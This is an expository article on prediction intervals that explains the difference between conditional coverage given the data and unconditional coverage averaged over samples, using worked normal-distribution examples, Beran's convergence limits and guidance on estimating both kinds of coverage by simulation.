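# Conditional and unconditional coverage of prediction intervals

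## Prediction intervals and the two kinds of coverage

A prediction interval is a range of values computed from data to contain a future observation with a stated probability, such as 95%. Manufacturers use prediction intervals to decide how much cash to hold against warranty claims, and medical laboratories sometimes use them to define the normal range for a test. Statisticians call the future observation the predictand and usually write it as Y. The stated probability is the nominal level, 1 − α, so a 95% interval has α = 0.05.

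The phrase "a 95% chance of containing Y" can describe either a particular interval or the method that produced it. An interval's conditional coverage is the probability that the next observation falls between its endpoints, given the data already observed. The method's unconditional coverage is how often its intervals contain their Y over all the data sets that might have been observed. Unconditional coverage is the average of conditional coverage over data sets, so it can be exactly 95% even when hardly any single interval has a 95% chance of containing its Y.

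Contini, Spence and Stanley warn in *Introducing prediction intervals for sample means* that people sometimes read the more familiar confidence intervals as prediction intervals. A confidence interval is about a parameter, meaning a fixed feature of the population such as its mean. Proschan's *Confidence and Tolerance Intervals for the Normal Distribution*, a 1952 report for the US National Bureau of Standards, gives an example in which an engineer measures the voltages of 30 batteries from a production line and finds a mean of 7.52 and a standard deviation of 0.90. The 95% prediction interval for one more battery runs from 5.65 to 9.39. The 95% confidence interval for the mean voltage of the whole line, from the same data, runs only from about 7.18 to 7.86. Measuring more batteries would shrink the confidence interval towards a single point, because the estimate of the mean would become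 more precise, but the prediction interval would stay wide because individual batteries would still differ.

### The interval for one more normal observation

Suppose the data are n independent draws from a normal population whose mean μ and standard deviation σ are both unknown, and Y is one further draw. Let x̄ be the sample mean and s the sample standard deviation (with n − 1 in the denominator). The standard interval is

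x̄ ± t · s · √(1 + 1/n)

where t is the point that Student's t distribution with n − 1 degrees of freedom exceeds with probability α/2.

The formula comes from the distribution of the prediction error, Y − x̄. The new observation and the sample mean both have mean μ, with variances σ² and σ²/n. Because Y is independent of the sample, the variances add, and the error has variance σ²(1 + 1/n). Since σ is unknown, we divide the error by s√(1 + 1/n) instead. The ratio follows the t distribution with n − 1 degrees of freedom whatever the values of μ and σ, which makes it a pivot. It therefore lies between −t and t with probability 1 − α, and solving that inequality for Y gives the interval.

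In the prediction interval x̄ ± t s√(1 + 1/n), the 1 under the square root allows for the scatter of the new observation, and the 1/n allows for the error in x̄ as an estimate of μ. Using t instead of the normal value, which is 1.96 for a 95% interval, allows for the error in s as an estimate of σ. If σ were known, 1.96 would be correct and σ would replace s, but the 1/n would still be needed. Dropping the 1 gives the confidence interval for μ.

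This result is due to Fisher (1935), who posed the problem in *The Fiducial Argument in Statistical Inference* as one about an additional observation "not yet made". The term "prediction interval" came later. Proschan's 1952 report still used "confidence interval for a single future observation". According to Tian, Nordman and Meeker (2022), in *Methods to Compute Prediction Intervals*, Proschan suggested "prediction interval" in the 1953 journal version because "confidence interval" generally refers to population parameters.

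### Coverage given the data, and coverage on average

Proschan already pointed out that if the engineer repeatedly draws 30 batteries, computes an interval, and tests one more battery against it, 95% of the tested batteries will fall inside their intervals. But if the engineer keeps the interval 5.65 to 9.39 and tests thousands of further batteries against it, the share that falls inside might be 92% or 97%, depending on how typical the original 30 were.

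In symbols, let D be the observed data, θ the unknown parameters (here μ and σ) and PI(D) the interval that the method produces from D. Conditional coverage is

C(D) = Pr(Y ∈ PI(D) | D; θ)

and unconditional coverage is its mean over repeated data sets,

E[C(D)] = Pr(Y ∈ PI(D); θ).

The two sides of the second line are equal by the law of total probability, because the overall chance of success is the average of the chances for each possible data set, weighted by how often that data set arises.

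C(D) is random in the same sense that x̄ is, because a different sample would have changed the endpoints and the probability between them. Unconditional coverage averages over D, so it is fixed for a given method, θ and sample size. For the normal interval above, it is 1 − α at every θ.

An old experiment illustrates both quantities, because the true probabilities are known. In 1900 students of Emanuel Czuber drew balls from an urn of six, putting each one back, and recorded how often ball number 1 came up in every 100 draws. Counts like these are close to normal. Shafer and Vovk (2007), in *A Tutorial on Conformal Prediction*, use the first 19 counts, with mean 16.53 and standard deviation 3.32, to predict the twentieth. The formula gives roughly 9.4 to 23.7, which means a whole number from 10 to 23. (Shafer and Vovk print 9.55 to 23.51, apparently without the factor √(20/19), but the whole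 numbers are the same.) The twentieth count was 16, which is inside the interval. Ball number 1 has a 1 in 6 chance on each draw, so the binomial distribution gives C(D) for these 19 counts, the chance that a new count lands between 10 and 23, as about 94%.

C(D) has a definite value for the interval 5.65 to 9.39, but the battery engineer can't calculate it without knowing the true mean and standard deviation of the production line. Shafer and Vovk put the point in terms of betting. Before anyone has collected data, a person can safely offer odds of 19 to 1 on the interval's success and take either side. Once the data are in, that person may want to withdraw the offer. Fisher seems to have thought that the 95% would hold even against a gambler who had seen the sample, but this turned out to be wrong.

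Classification gives a clear example of the difference. A method that sorts objects into one of two classes can output a set of classes that it predicts will contain the right one. Such a method can have exactly 95% unconditional coverage while occasionally producing an empty set or a set with both classes in it. Anyone who sees the empty set knows the prediction has failed, and anyone who sees both classes knows it has succeeded. The method still has 95% coverage overall, but 95% is no use as betting odds for either of these sets.

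When the new observation is drawn from the same population, C(D) is the share of the population that lies between the endpoints. Proschan used this fact and a theorem that Paulson published in 1943 to show that an interval contains a single future observation with probability 95% exactly when it contains, on average over samples, 95% of the population. This guarantee is weaker than that of a tolerance interval, which contains at least a stated share of the population with a stated confidence.

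Statisticians disagree about which kind of coverage to focus on. Tian, Nordman and Meeker (2021), in *Constructing Prediction Intervals Using the Likelihood Ratio Statistic*, judge methods by unconditional coverage because it is a fixed property of the method, whereas a quantity that changes with every sample can't be used to rank methods. *Bootstrap prediction intervals with asymptotic conditional validity and unconditional guarantees* (2020) argues that the conditional probability is more fundamental, because anyone making a prediction has already seen the data, and averaging over data sets that did not occur ignores this. Both arguments seem right for their own purposes, the first for choosing a method and the second for interpreting a result. In practice, though, the conditional coverage C(D), which a forecaster would most like to know, depends on unknown parameters.

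### Grading a method

Most terms for grading methods refer to unconditional coverage. A method is exact if its unconditional coverage equals the nominal level at every θ, conservative if the coverage is at least the nominal level, and asymptotically correct if the coverage approaches the nominal level as the sample grows. The normal interval is exact only for normal populations. According to lecture notes from Worcester Polytechnic Institute (WPI), the central limit theorem makes confidence intervals for a mean approximately valid when the population isn't normal and the sample is reasonably large, but it doesn't do this for prediction intervals. Averaging many observations brings the distribution of the mean close to normal, while a single future observation still has the population's distribution.

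The plug-in interval, which treats estimated parameters as if they were the true ones, is the usual example of a method that is asymptotically correct but not exact. If μ and σ were known, the 95% interval for Y would be μ ± 1.96σ. The plug-in version is x̄ ± 1.96s. It accounts for the scatter of the new observation but not for the error in estimating μ and σ, so it is always too narrow. Proschan warned that experimenters who use sample values in this way "may be seriously deluding themselves".

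How much it matters depends on n. The second column below gives Proschan's multipliers of s for an exact 95% interval. The last two columns follow from the t distribution.

| Sample size n | Exact prediction interval, multiple of s | Plug-in interval, multiple of s | Confidence interval for μ, multiple of s | Unconditional coverage of the plug-in interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 15.562 | 1.960 | 8.985 | 64.4% |
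| 10 | 2.372 | 1.960 | 0.715 | 90.6% |
| 30 | 2.079 | 1.960 | 0.373 | 93.6% |
| 120 | 1.988 | 1.960 | 0.181 | 94.7% |

With 10 observations, the plug-in interval misses almost twice as often as it should. With 30, its coverage is about 1.4 percentage points too low, roughly a third of the shortfall with 10. This fits the general result that Tian and colleagues report in their 2022 review that, under regularity conditions, the error in a plug-in method's coverage shrinks in proportion to 1/n.

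Given enough data, plug-in intervals are mostly fine for predicting one new observation. *Predicting the Number of Future Events* (Tian, Meng and colleagues, 2020) describes a common problem where they are not. A company puts 10,000 units into service, 80 fail within 48 months, and management wants a prediction interval for the number of failures among the remaining 9,920 over the next 12 months. In this problem, the plug-in method's coverage does not converge to the nominal level, however many units there are.

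When Y is a single observation, its scatter stays the same size as n grows, while the estimation error becomes negligible by comparison. When Y is a count over nearly the whole sample, its random scatter grows like √n. The error in the estimated failure probability shrinks like 1/√n, but it applies to about n units, so its effect on the predicted count also grows like √n. Neither source of error becomes negligible relative to the other as n grows. If the estimation error is much larger than the random scatter, the coverage of a one-sided plug-in bound falls towards 50%.

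### Other names for the same things

Terminology varies across this literature. Beran (1992), in *Controlling Conditional Coverage Probability in Prediction*, calls unconditional coverage "overall coverage probability", and other authors prefer "mean" or "expected" coverage. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019), in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, call it "marginal". Often it is just "coverage probability", so a paper that reports 95% coverage without elaborating almost certainly means unconditional coverage. Vovk, Nouretdinov and Gammerman (2018), in *On-line predictive linear regression*, call a method "weakly valid" when its probability of error equals the chosen level, which is what most statisticians mean by exact.

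Tian and colleagues point out in the 2022 review that some authors, especially in nonparametric statistics, use "exact" for methods that are only conservative. MathWorld's *Prediction Interval* requires coverage of at least 1 − α, so under its definition conservative methods produce prediction intervals, but the plug-in interval for a normal sample is not one.

"Conditional" causes the most confusion, because coverage can be conditional on different things. C(D) is conditional on the data that produced the interval. In machine learning, where those data are the training set, this is called "training-conditional coverage", as in *Training-conditional coverage for distribution-free predictive inference* (2022). Barber and colleagues use "conditional" for coverage of new cases with particular characteristics, such as patients of a given age, rather than coverage across all patients. A method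 can do well on either kind of conditional coverage and badly on the other.

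## Why the coverage of one interval differs from the average

The battery engineer's 95% interval might contain 92% or 97% of future batteries, depending on which 30 are in the sample. Suppose first that the engineer knows σ from years of earlier production and has to estimate only the mean μ. The interval's coverage then depends on the sample only through how far the sample mean x̄ is from μ.

### Coverage when only the mean is uncertain

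With σ known, the exact 95% interval is x̄ ± 1.96σ√(1 + 1/n). It is easiest to measure everything from μ in units of σ. Let d = (x̄ − μ)/σ be the error in the centre of the interval, and let h = 1.96√(1 + 1/n) be its half-width. On this scale the interval runs from d − h to d + h and the next observation is a standard normal variable, so

C(D) = Φ(d + h) − Φ(d − h)

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. The data affect conditional coverage only through d.

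With 10 observations, h is 2.056 and the standard error of x̄ is σ/√10, or about 0.316σ. The formula then gives these values:

| Distance of x̄ from μ | d | Conditional coverage | Share of samples at least this far off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 96.0% | 100% |
| 1 standard error | 0.316 | 95.0% | 31.7% |
| 2 standard errors | 0.632 | 91.9% | 4.6% |
| 3 standard errors | 0.949 | 86.5% | 0.3% |

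When the sample mean x̄ exactly equals the true mean, the interval's coverage is 96.0%, not 95%, because the factor √(1 + 1/n) widens every interval to allow for error in x̄, and this sample has none. This is the highest coverage possible for a sample of 10. Moving the centre in either direction adds a thin slice from one tail of the normal curve and removes a thicker slice from the other side, nearer the peak. The slices are almost equal at first but differ more as the centre moves further, so coverage falls by 1.0 percentage point over the first standard error, 3.1 over the second and 5.5 over the third.

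### Why the average is exactly 95%

Over repeated samples, d is normal with mean 0 and variance 1/n. Let Z be a standard normal variable independent of d. For a given d, Φ(d + h) is the probability that Z − d is less than h. Over repeated samples, Z − d is normal with mean 0 and variance 1 + 1/n, so the average of Φ(d + h) is Φ(h/√(1 + 1/n)) = Φ(1.96) = 97.5%. By the same argument, the average of Φ(d − h) is 2.5%, so the average coverage is 95%.

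Conditional coverage averaged over samples equals unconditional coverage, and this doesn't depend on the normal distribution. In the proof that Proschan takes from Paulson, Y has density f and is independent of the data, so conditional coverage is the integral of f between the interval's endpoints. Averaging this integral over the joint distribution of the endpoints gives the probability that Y falls between them, which is the unconditional coverage.

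When Y depends on the data, as in the warranty problem, the argument still works if f is the density of Y given the data. The general version is called the tower rule, and it holds for bad methods as well as good ones. For the plug-in interval with 10 observations, conditional coverage averages 90.6%, which is the method's unconditional coverage.

The rule also makes conditional coverage the stronger thing to control. Suppose a method's conditional coverage is within a small margin ξ of the nominal level for nearly all samples. Zhang and Politis point out in *Bootstrap prediction intervals with asymptotic conditional validity and unconditional guarantees* that

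|E[C(D)] − (1 − α)| ≤ ξ + Pr(|C(D) − (1 − α)| > ξ).

Samples inside the margin contribute at most ξ to the average error, and the others contribute at most 1 each. So if conditional coverage converges to the nominal level as n grows, unconditional coverage does too. This can be useful in proofs where unconditional coverage is hard to calculate directly. The method in *Moment-Calibrated Conformal Prediction with Side Information* (2026) gives its past data points unequal weights, so the usual direct calculation doesn't work. The paper instead bounds the conditional coverage first and then averages.

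Correct unconditional coverage does not guarantee that conditional coverage is close to the target. A method that reports the whole number line for 95% of samples and an empty set for the rest has exactly 95% unconditional coverage at every sample size, but its conditional coverage is always 0% or 100%.

### Why about 68% of samples reach 95%

In the table above, coverage falls to 95.0% when x̄ is almost exactly one standard error from μ. This is not a coincidence of n = 10. Write z for 1.96, φ(z) for the height of the normal curve at z, and Z for the number of standard errors between x̄ and μ, so that Z² = nd². For small d, a Taylor expansion of the coverage formula gives

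C(D) ≈ 1 − α + (z·φ(z)/n) · (1 − Z²).

The 1 inside the last bracket comes from the extra width of the interval, and the Z² comes from the error in its centre. Coverage is at least nominal when Z² is at most 1, meaning that x̄ is within one standard error of μ. This happens for about 68.3% of samples, so the guarantee level, the probability that a sample's conditional coverage is at least nominal, is about 68%. The exact figure for 10 observations is 68.7%. The approximation also gives the correct average coverage, because Z² has a mean of 1 and the bracket therefore has a mean of 0.

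Zhang and Politis derive this result for linear regression, which reduces to the sample mean when there are no explanatory variables. The share of samples whose interval reaches its nominal coverage, about 68%, doesn't depend on the sample size or the nominal level. For example, a 99% interval computed from 1,000 observations with σ known has less than 99% coverage for about 32% of samples, although the shortfall is tiny.

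Coverage can average 95% even when 68% of samples have at least 95% coverage, because the samples below 95% miss it by more than the others exceed it. With 10 observations, the samples that reach 95% exceed it by about 0.7 points on average, and the rest fall short by about 1.6 points. The median coverage is 95.6%, and one sample in 20 has coverage below 92.1%.

Zhang and Politis widen the interval by an amount that depends on the guarantee level, which is how often the forecaster wants the interval's coverage to reach the nominal level. Raising the guarantee level adds little width here. By their formula, a 90% guarantee level with 10 observations requires a half-width of about 2.23σ, compared with 2.06σ for the standard interval.

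### When the standard deviation is estimated too

In practice the engineer has to estimate σ as well, which adds a second and larger source of variation. The interval is now x̄ ± t·s·√(1 + 1/n). With 10 observations t is 2.262, so the half-width is 2.373s. Conditional coverage is

C(D) = Φ(d + 2.373s/σ) − Φ(d − 2.373s/σ)

and it depends on the sample through both d and the ratio s/σ.

| Distance of x̄ from μ | s = 0.7σ | s = σ | s = 1.3σ |
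|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90.3% | 98.2% | 99.8% |
| 1 standard error | 88.7% | 97.7% | 99.7% |
| 2 standard errors | 83.7% | 95.8% | 99.3% |

The interval from a sample that estimates both parameters perfectly has 98.2% coverage, well above the nominal 95%. The t multiplier is larger than 1.96 to make up for samples in which s is too small, but it applies to every sample, including those in which s is accurate. With 10 observations, s is below 0.7σ in about 12% of samples and above 1.3σ in about 8.5%.

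Errors in s affect coverage more than errors in x̄. In the row for a perfectly centred interval, reducing s from σ to 0.7σ lowers coverage by 7.9 points, while increasing it to 1.3σ raises coverage by only 1.6. Widening the interval adds little coverage because little probability remains outside it, whereas narrowing it removes regions where the normal density is higher.

This skews the distribution of C(D) to the left, with most samples somewhat above 95% and a long tail far below it. Errors in the interval's centre add to the skew because they can only reduce coverage. With 10 observations, the median coverage is about 97%, but one sample in 20 has more than 99.8% and one in 20 has less than about 83%.

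Coverage rises with s, so the narrow intervals, which look the most precise, are the most likely to have coverage below the nominal level. The engineer can't compute s/σ, but could reasonably treat an unusually small s as a warning that the interval may be too narrow if they know how much batteries from similar lines usually vary.

The guarantee level in this example is about 66%, close to the figure for known σ. As n grows, the skew fades, and samples divide more evenly between those with coverage above the nominal level and those with coverage below it. The guarantee level falls to about 55% by 100 observations and continues towards 50%. This is why the documentation of EnvStats, a package for the statistical language R, warns against reading a prediction interval as a tolerance interval. EnvStats' *Tolerance Interval for a Normal Distribution*, citing a 1970 book by Guttman, puts the confidence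 that a prediction interval contains its stated share of the population at "usually around 50%".

### How the gap shrinks as the sample grows

The Taylor formula shows that when σ is known, the gap between a two-sided interval's conditional coverage and its nominal level shrinks in proportion to 1/n. This is unusually fast, and it happens because coverage gained on one side of the interval largely offsets coverage lost on the other. If the engineer only wants an upper bound, to be 95% sure that the next voltage is below some value, there is no second side to offset the error, so the gap shrinks more slowly.

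The exact upper bound with σ known is x̄ + 1.645σ√(1 + 1/n). Its conditional coverage is Φ(d + 1.645√(1 + 1/n)), where d = (x̄ − μ)/σ is the error in x̄ in units of σ. With 10 observations, coverage is 95.8% if x̄ is exactly right, 92.1% if it is one standard error too low, and 97.9% if it is one standard error too high. Near the nominal level, coverage changes by about φ(1.645) = 0.103 for each unit of d, and d has a standard deviation of 1/√n. The standard deviation of conditional coverage is then about 0.103/√n, which is 3.3 percentage points with 10 observations, 1.0 with 100 and 0.3 with 1,000.

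A two-sided interval with σ estimated behaves the same way. If s is a little too small, the interval loses coverage at both ends, so the errors don't cancel. For a 95% interval, the standard deviation of C(D) is about 0.162/√n in large samples. With σ known, it is about 0.162/n, so with 100 observations, estimating σ makes the standard deviation of conditional coverage roughly ten times as large.

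An expansion that Tian and colleagues set out in their 2022 review explains why the average behaves so much better than the individual interval. Take a plug-in bound based on an estimate θ̂ of a single parameter θ, and let κ(θ̂) be its conditional coverage. If θ̂ were equal to θ, coverage would be exactly 1 − α. For θ̂ near θ,

κ(θ̂) ≈ 1 − α + (θ̂ − θ)·κ′(θ) + ½(θ̂ − θ)²·κ″(θ).

The estimation error θ̂ − θ is typically of size 1/√n, so in any one sample the linear term is also of size 1/√n, and it can be positive or negative. Over many samples the positive and negative errors cancel, except for any bias in the estimate, which is usually only of order 1/n. The squared term is also of order 1/n, and it doesn't cancel because a square is never negative. Conditional coverage is therefore off by something like 1/√n, and unconditional coverage by something like 1/n. For the two-sided interval with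 σ known, coverage is highest when x̄ = μ, so κ′ is zero there and only the squared term remains.

In the expansion, the leftover error in the average coverage is roughly c/n for some constant c that is the same for every sample. A statistician can remove most of this error by shifting the nominal level slightly, and can find the right shift by simulation. The linear term can't be corrected this way because it depends on whether this particular estimate came out too high or too low, which the forecaster doesn't know.

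### Beran's limit

Beran proved a general version of this in 1992. In sufficiently regular models, a statistician can construct prediction regions whose unconditional coverage converges to the nominal level at rate n^(−r), for any positive integer r. The conditional coverage of these regions usually can't converge at a rate faster than n^(−1/2), however they are constructed. Exceptions include the two-sided interval with σ known.

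Beran's *Calibrating prediction regions* (1990) examines how correcting average coverage affects individual intervals. In regular models, the conditional coverage of the basic region is approximately normally distributed around the nominal level in large samples, and the error in its unconditional coverage shrinks like 1/n. Calibration makes that error shrink like 1/n², but to a first approximation it does not change the spread of conditional coverage. The paper also establishes a lower bound on that spread, so an uncalibrated region may already have about as little spread as any method could achieve.

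Take the upper bound with σ known and 100 observations. The plug-in bound x̄ + 1.645σ has an unconditional coverage of 94.9%, and the exact bound has 95.0%. If x̄ is one standard error too low, the conditional coverage is 93.9% for the plug-in bound and 94.0% for the exact bound. If x̄ is one standard error too high, it is 95.9% and 96.0%. The correction raises coverage by about a tenth of a point in both cases, so the two-point gap between them stays almost the same.

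The limit also applies to forecasts of several quantities at once. Beran (1992), in *Simultaneous prediction regions*, compares two ways of making a set of prediction statements hold jointly. The more elaborate one reduces the error in unconditional coverage from order 1/n to order 1/n², but given the data, the two perform equally well in large samples. Beran attributes this to "intrinsic limits" on how far anyone can control conditional coverage.

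*Rolling Conformal Prediction in Sequential Model Training* (2026) proves that for independent observations from any one distribution, whatever its shape, the conditional coverage of the paper's intervals is at least 1 − 2α minus a term of the same order, n^(−1/2). This bound doesn't rule out faster convergence.

### With 10, 100 or 1,000 observations

A forecaster can use these results to decide what to worry about at a given sample size. The table below is for the two-sided 95% prediction interval for one more observation from a normal population whose mean and standard deviation are both estimated. The second column gives the average coverage lost by using the plug-in interval instead of the exact one. The other two columns describe the exact interval.

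| Sample size n | Average coverage lost by the plug-in interval | Range of conditional coverage for the middle 90% of samples | Guarantee level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4.4 points | 83% to 99.8% | 66% |
| 100 | 0.4 points | 92.0% to 97.3% | 55% |
| 1,000 | 0.04 points | 94.1% to 95.8% | 52% |

Both problems are severe with 10 observations. The exact interval is clearly worth using, but its 95% coverage is an average, and the one interval the forecaster has could easily have 85% or 99% coverage. If coverage below 95% would have serious consequences, the forecaster should probably use a wider interval with a stated guarantee level.

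With 100 observations, switching from the plug-in to the exact interval raises average coverage by less than half a percentage point, while sampling variation typically moves the coverage of a single interval by more than one and a half points. Refining the average further is hardly worthwhile for someone who will use only one interval. It can still matter to a company that issues thousands of intervals from separate data sets, because a systematic shortfall remains after the sampling variation averages out.

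With 1,000 observations, the two kinds of coverage are close enough that most forecasters can ignore the difference. The assumption of a normal population is probably a bigger concern at that sample size, and a larger sample does not make it more accurate.

Collecting ten times as much data divides the error in the plug-in interval's average coverage by about 10, but divides the spread of conditional coverage by only about 3.2, the square root of 10. Forty years before Beran's theorem, Albert and Johnson (1951), in *On the Estimation of Central Intervals which Contain Assigned Proportions*, calculated the smallest sample from a normal distribution that would keep the fluctuation of coverage around its expected value within chosen limits. By the large-sample formula above, keeping the conditional coverage of a 95% interval between 93% and 97% for 95% of samples takes about 250 observations,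 and keeping it between 94% and 96% takes about 1,000.

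## Estimating both kinds of coverage by simulation

The normal interval is unusual because both kinds of coverage have formulas. For most other prediction intervals, statisticians have to estimate coverage by simulation. They choose the true parameter values, generate many data sets from them, and compute an interval from each. Because they know the true parameters, they can find the conditional coverage C(D) of every simulated interval, which the battery engineer could not do for the real interval.

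### One algorithm for both

The algorithm has an outer loop over data sets and an inner step that scores each interval:

1. Fix the parameters θ and the sample size n.
2. Draw a data set D from the model with those parameters.
3. Compute the interval PI(D) from D alone, as a forecaster who did not know θ would.
4. Find the interval's conditional coverage C(D), this time using the true θ.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4, with a new data set each time, until there are S replications.

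The simulation produces S conditional coverages. By the tower rule, their average estimates the method's unconditional coverage. Their histogram shows how much conditional coverage varies between data sets, and the proportion at or above the nominal level estimates the guarantee level.

Suppose we compute the exact 95% interval for one more battery from 10 observations, and in one replication the sample mean is one standard error from μ and s is 0.7σ. This interval has 88.7% coverage, as the earlier table shows. If the next sample has the same error in its mean but s equals σ, its interval has 97.7% coverage. After several thousand replications, the average coverage settles at 95%, and the histogram of coverages has the lopsided shape described earlier.

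Wu and Politis (2024), in *Deep Limit Model-free Prediction in Regression*, use this nested design to test intervals computed from neural networks. Their intervals depend on explanatory variables as well as on the training data, so the simulation has an extra layer. For one training set and one test point (a set of values for the explanatory variables), they simulate many outcomes and record the share inside the interval. They then average these shares over 200 training sets, citing the tower rule, and then over 2,000 test points.

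Wu and Politis also report a standard deviation of coverage, but they calculate it after averaging over training sets at each of the 2,000 test points, so it measures how coverage varies between test points. Measuring how coverage varies between training sets would require the 200 separate results for each test point.

### Three ways to score an interval

The main choice is how to carry out step 4. If the distribution of Y given the data has a formula, the simulation can use it to calculate C(D) exactly. Let G(y) be the probability, given D and θ, that Y is at most y. For a continuous predictand, an interval from L to U has

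C(D) = G(U) − G(L).

For a count, G(L − 1) replaces G(L), because L itself is inside the interval.

The warranty problem has such a formula. Tian and colleagues show that, given the data, the number of future failures among the units still working has a binomial distribution. In the example with 10,000 units and 80 failures, the distribution has 9,920 trials, and its success probability p is the chance that a unit that has lasted 48 months fails within the next 12. The interval has to be calculated from an estimate of p, but step 4 uses the true value.

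Often G has no convenient formula, but Y is easy to simulate. The statistician can then draw m values of Y from its distribution given D and use the share that fall inside the interval as an estimate Ĉ of C(D).

The simplest option is to draw one future value for each data set and record 1 if it falls inside the interval and 0 if it doesn't. The average of these scores is the proportion of replications in which the interval contained the future value.

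All three approaches give the right unconditional coverage on average. They differ in Monte Carlo error (the random error from using a finite number of replications) and in what they show about conditional coverage.

### The Monte Carlo error

Write c for unconditional coverage, Var(C) for the variance of conditional coverage between data sets, and E{·} for an average over data sets. With exact scoring, the estimate of c is the mean of S independent values of C, so its variance is

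Var(C)/S.

With m futures per data set, there is a second source of error. Given the data, the number of futures inside the interval is binomial with m trials and probability C, so the variance of Ĉ around C is C(1 − C)/m. The law of total variance adds the average of this quantity to the variance of C itself. The variance of the final estimate is

[Var(C) + E{C(1 − C)}/m]/S.

Setting m = 1 gives the result for single futures. Since Var(C) = E{C²} − c² and E{C(1 − C)} = c − E{C²}, the E{C²} terms cancel, leaving

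c(1 − c)/S.

The variance of the single-future estimate depends only on c, whether conditional coverage is almost constant or varies wildly.

Suppose a simulation has S = 5,000 and c = 0.95, and C has a standard deviation of 0.05. (The standard deviation is about 0.06 for the exact normal interval with 10 observations.) Then Var(C) is 0.0025 and E{C(1 − C)} is 0.045, which gives the following results.

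| Futures per data set | Standard error of the estimated unconditional coverage | Apparent standard deviation of conditional coverage |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0031 | 0.218 |
| 10 | 0.0012 | 0.084 |
| 100 | 0.0008 | 0.054 |
| 1,000 | 0.0007 | 0.050 |
| Exact scoring | 0.0007 | 0.050 |

A standard error of 0.0031 means that the estimate will usually land within about 0.6 percentage points of the truth. A study that finds 94.5% coverage using 5,000 single futures has therefore not shown that the method falls short of 95%. Exact scoring reduces the margin to about 0.14 points. Matching that with single futures would take 95,000 data sets, 19 times as many.

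The benefit of exact scoring depends on how much C varies. Since E{C(1 − C)} can't be negative, Var(C) can't exceed c(1 − c). It reaches that limit only when every interval has a conditional coverage of 0% or 100%, as in the earlier method that gives the whole number line for 95% of samples and an empty set for the rest. Exact scoring then gains nothing, because every future gives the same result for a given interval. It helps most when C hardly varies, because nearly all the error in a single-future estimate then comes from the random draw of the future.

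### Seeing the spread of conditional coverage

Scoring each interval against a single future can't show how much conditional coverage varies, because each score is 1 with probability c and 0 otherwise, whatever the distribution of C. No analysis of the scores could distinguish a method whose every interval has exactly 95% coverage from the method that alternates between the whole line and the empty set, since both would produce a list of about 95% ones.

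Simulating two future observations per data set is enough to distinguish the two methods. Given the data, the chance that both fall inside the interval is C², so the share of replications in which both do estimates E{C²}. Subtracting the square of the average coverage gives Var(C). Both observations fall inside the interval in 90.25% of replications for the method with constant 95% coverage and in 95% for the other method. Two observations give only the variance of C, so drawing a histogram or estimating a guarantee level requires either exact coverages or a large m.

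When m is small, the histogram is too wide. Suppose every interval has exactly 95% coverage and a statistician estimates each one's coverage from 100 futures. The estimate will be 91% or less in about 6% of replications. It will be 95% or more in only about 62%, which makes the guarantee level look like 62% when it is really 100%.

To correct the variance, the statistician calculates the sample variance of the S estimates and subtracts the average of Ĉ(1 − Ĉ)/(m − 1), an unbiased estimate of the noise from the futures. Correcting the guarantee level is harder because that level depends on the whole shape of the distribution.

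Hulsman (2022), in *Distribution-Free Finite-Sample Guarantees and Split Conformal Prediction*, discusses the same problem for conformal prediction, which sets the width of an interval using a model's errors on a separate calibration set. The test set corresponds to the m futures. Hulsman points out that measured coverage varies more than true coverage when the test set is finite, which biases the estimated guarantee level. The distribution of conditional coverage is known for these intervals, so Hulsman can correct for the extra noise. For most other methods, the practical solution is to increase m.

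The required m grows with n, because conditional coverage varies less in larger samples. For the exact normal interval in large samples, Var(C) is about 0.026/n, and simulating the futures adds noise with a variance of about 0.0475/m. Keeping the apparent standard deviation of conditional coverage within 1% of the true one takes roughly 90 futures per observation, or 9,000 for a sample of 100 and 90,000 for a sample of 1,000. With 1,000 observations and only 1,000 futures per data set, the standard deviation would appear to be about 0.9 percentage points, when it is actually 0.5. For the normal interval, simulating futures is unnecessary because the formula for C(D) gives conditional coverage directly.

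Methods with good average coverage can have quite different histograms of conditional coverage. For example, Zhang and Politis prove in *Bootstrap prediction intervals with asymptotic conditional validity and unconditional guarantees* that, for a standard linear regression interval computed by resampling the model's residuals, there is about a 50% chance that the conditional coverage given the data will be below the nominal level. A simulation that reported only average coverage would not show this.

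### Choosing S and m

If only the average matters, the target standard error e should determine S. With exact scoring, S = Var(C)/e², and Var(C) is usually unknown, so it has to be estimated from a small pilot simulation. With single futures, S = c(1 − c)/e², which needs no pilot because the nominal level is a reasonable guess for c. At 95% coverage, a standard error of 0.005 takes 1,900 single futures, and 0.001 takes 47,500.

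Estimating the guarantee level takes more replications than estimating the average coverage to the same precision. The guarantee level is a proportion of data sets, so its standard error with exact scoring is √(g(1 − g)/S), where g is its true value and S is the number of replications. For the exact normal interval with 10 observations, g is about 66%, and 5,000 replications give a standard error of about 0.7 percentage points. The standard error of the average coverage in the same simulation is less than 0.1 points.

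When exact scoring isn't possible, the best m depends on computing costs. Suppose that generating a data set and computing its interval takes a times as long as drawing one future. For a fixed amount of computing time, the average coverage is most precise when

m = √(a · E{C(1 − C)}/Var(C)).

In the example with a standard deviation of 0.05, the ratio under the root is 18a. If the interval takes no longer to compute than a future, the best m is about 4, and the rest of the time should go to new data sets. If the interval takes 10,000 times as long, as a bootstrap interval might, the best m is about 420. These values of m are for estimating the average, and a good histogram may need more futures.

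Anyone comparing two methods should apply both to the same simulated data sets. For a normal population with σ known and 100 observations, the plug-in upper bound has unconditional coverage about 0.08 percentage points lower than the exact bound. Scoring each method on its own 5,000 data sets, with one future observation per data set, gives the estimated difference a standard error of 0.44 points, more than five times the true difference. Using the same data sets and future observations for both methods reduces the standard error to 0.04 points, because the scores differ only when the future observation lands between the two bounds. Computing each bound's conditional coverage exactly on the shared data sets reduces it to about 0.0002 points, because the two coverages rise and fall together from sample to sample and most of the variation cancels.

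Some methods compute the interval by simulation, which adds another number of draws, usually called B. B is a setting of the method, while S and m are settings of the test. A small B adds random error to the endpoints and so increases the variation in C. Testing a method with B = 5,000 therefore estimates its coverage at B = 5,000, and the result may be slightly different with another value.

### Common mistakes

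Perhaps the easiest mistake is to estimate unconditional coverage by simulating one data set, computing its interval, and drawing a million futures. This gives a very precise estimate of that interval's conditional coverage, but drawing more futures would not bring it any closer to the method's unconditional coverage. If C has a standard deviation of 0.05, then 5,000 futures checked against a single interval estimate the unconditional coverage with a standard error of 0.05. Using 50 data sets with 100 futures each reduces the standard error to 0.008, and using 5,000 data sets with one future each reduces it to 0.003.

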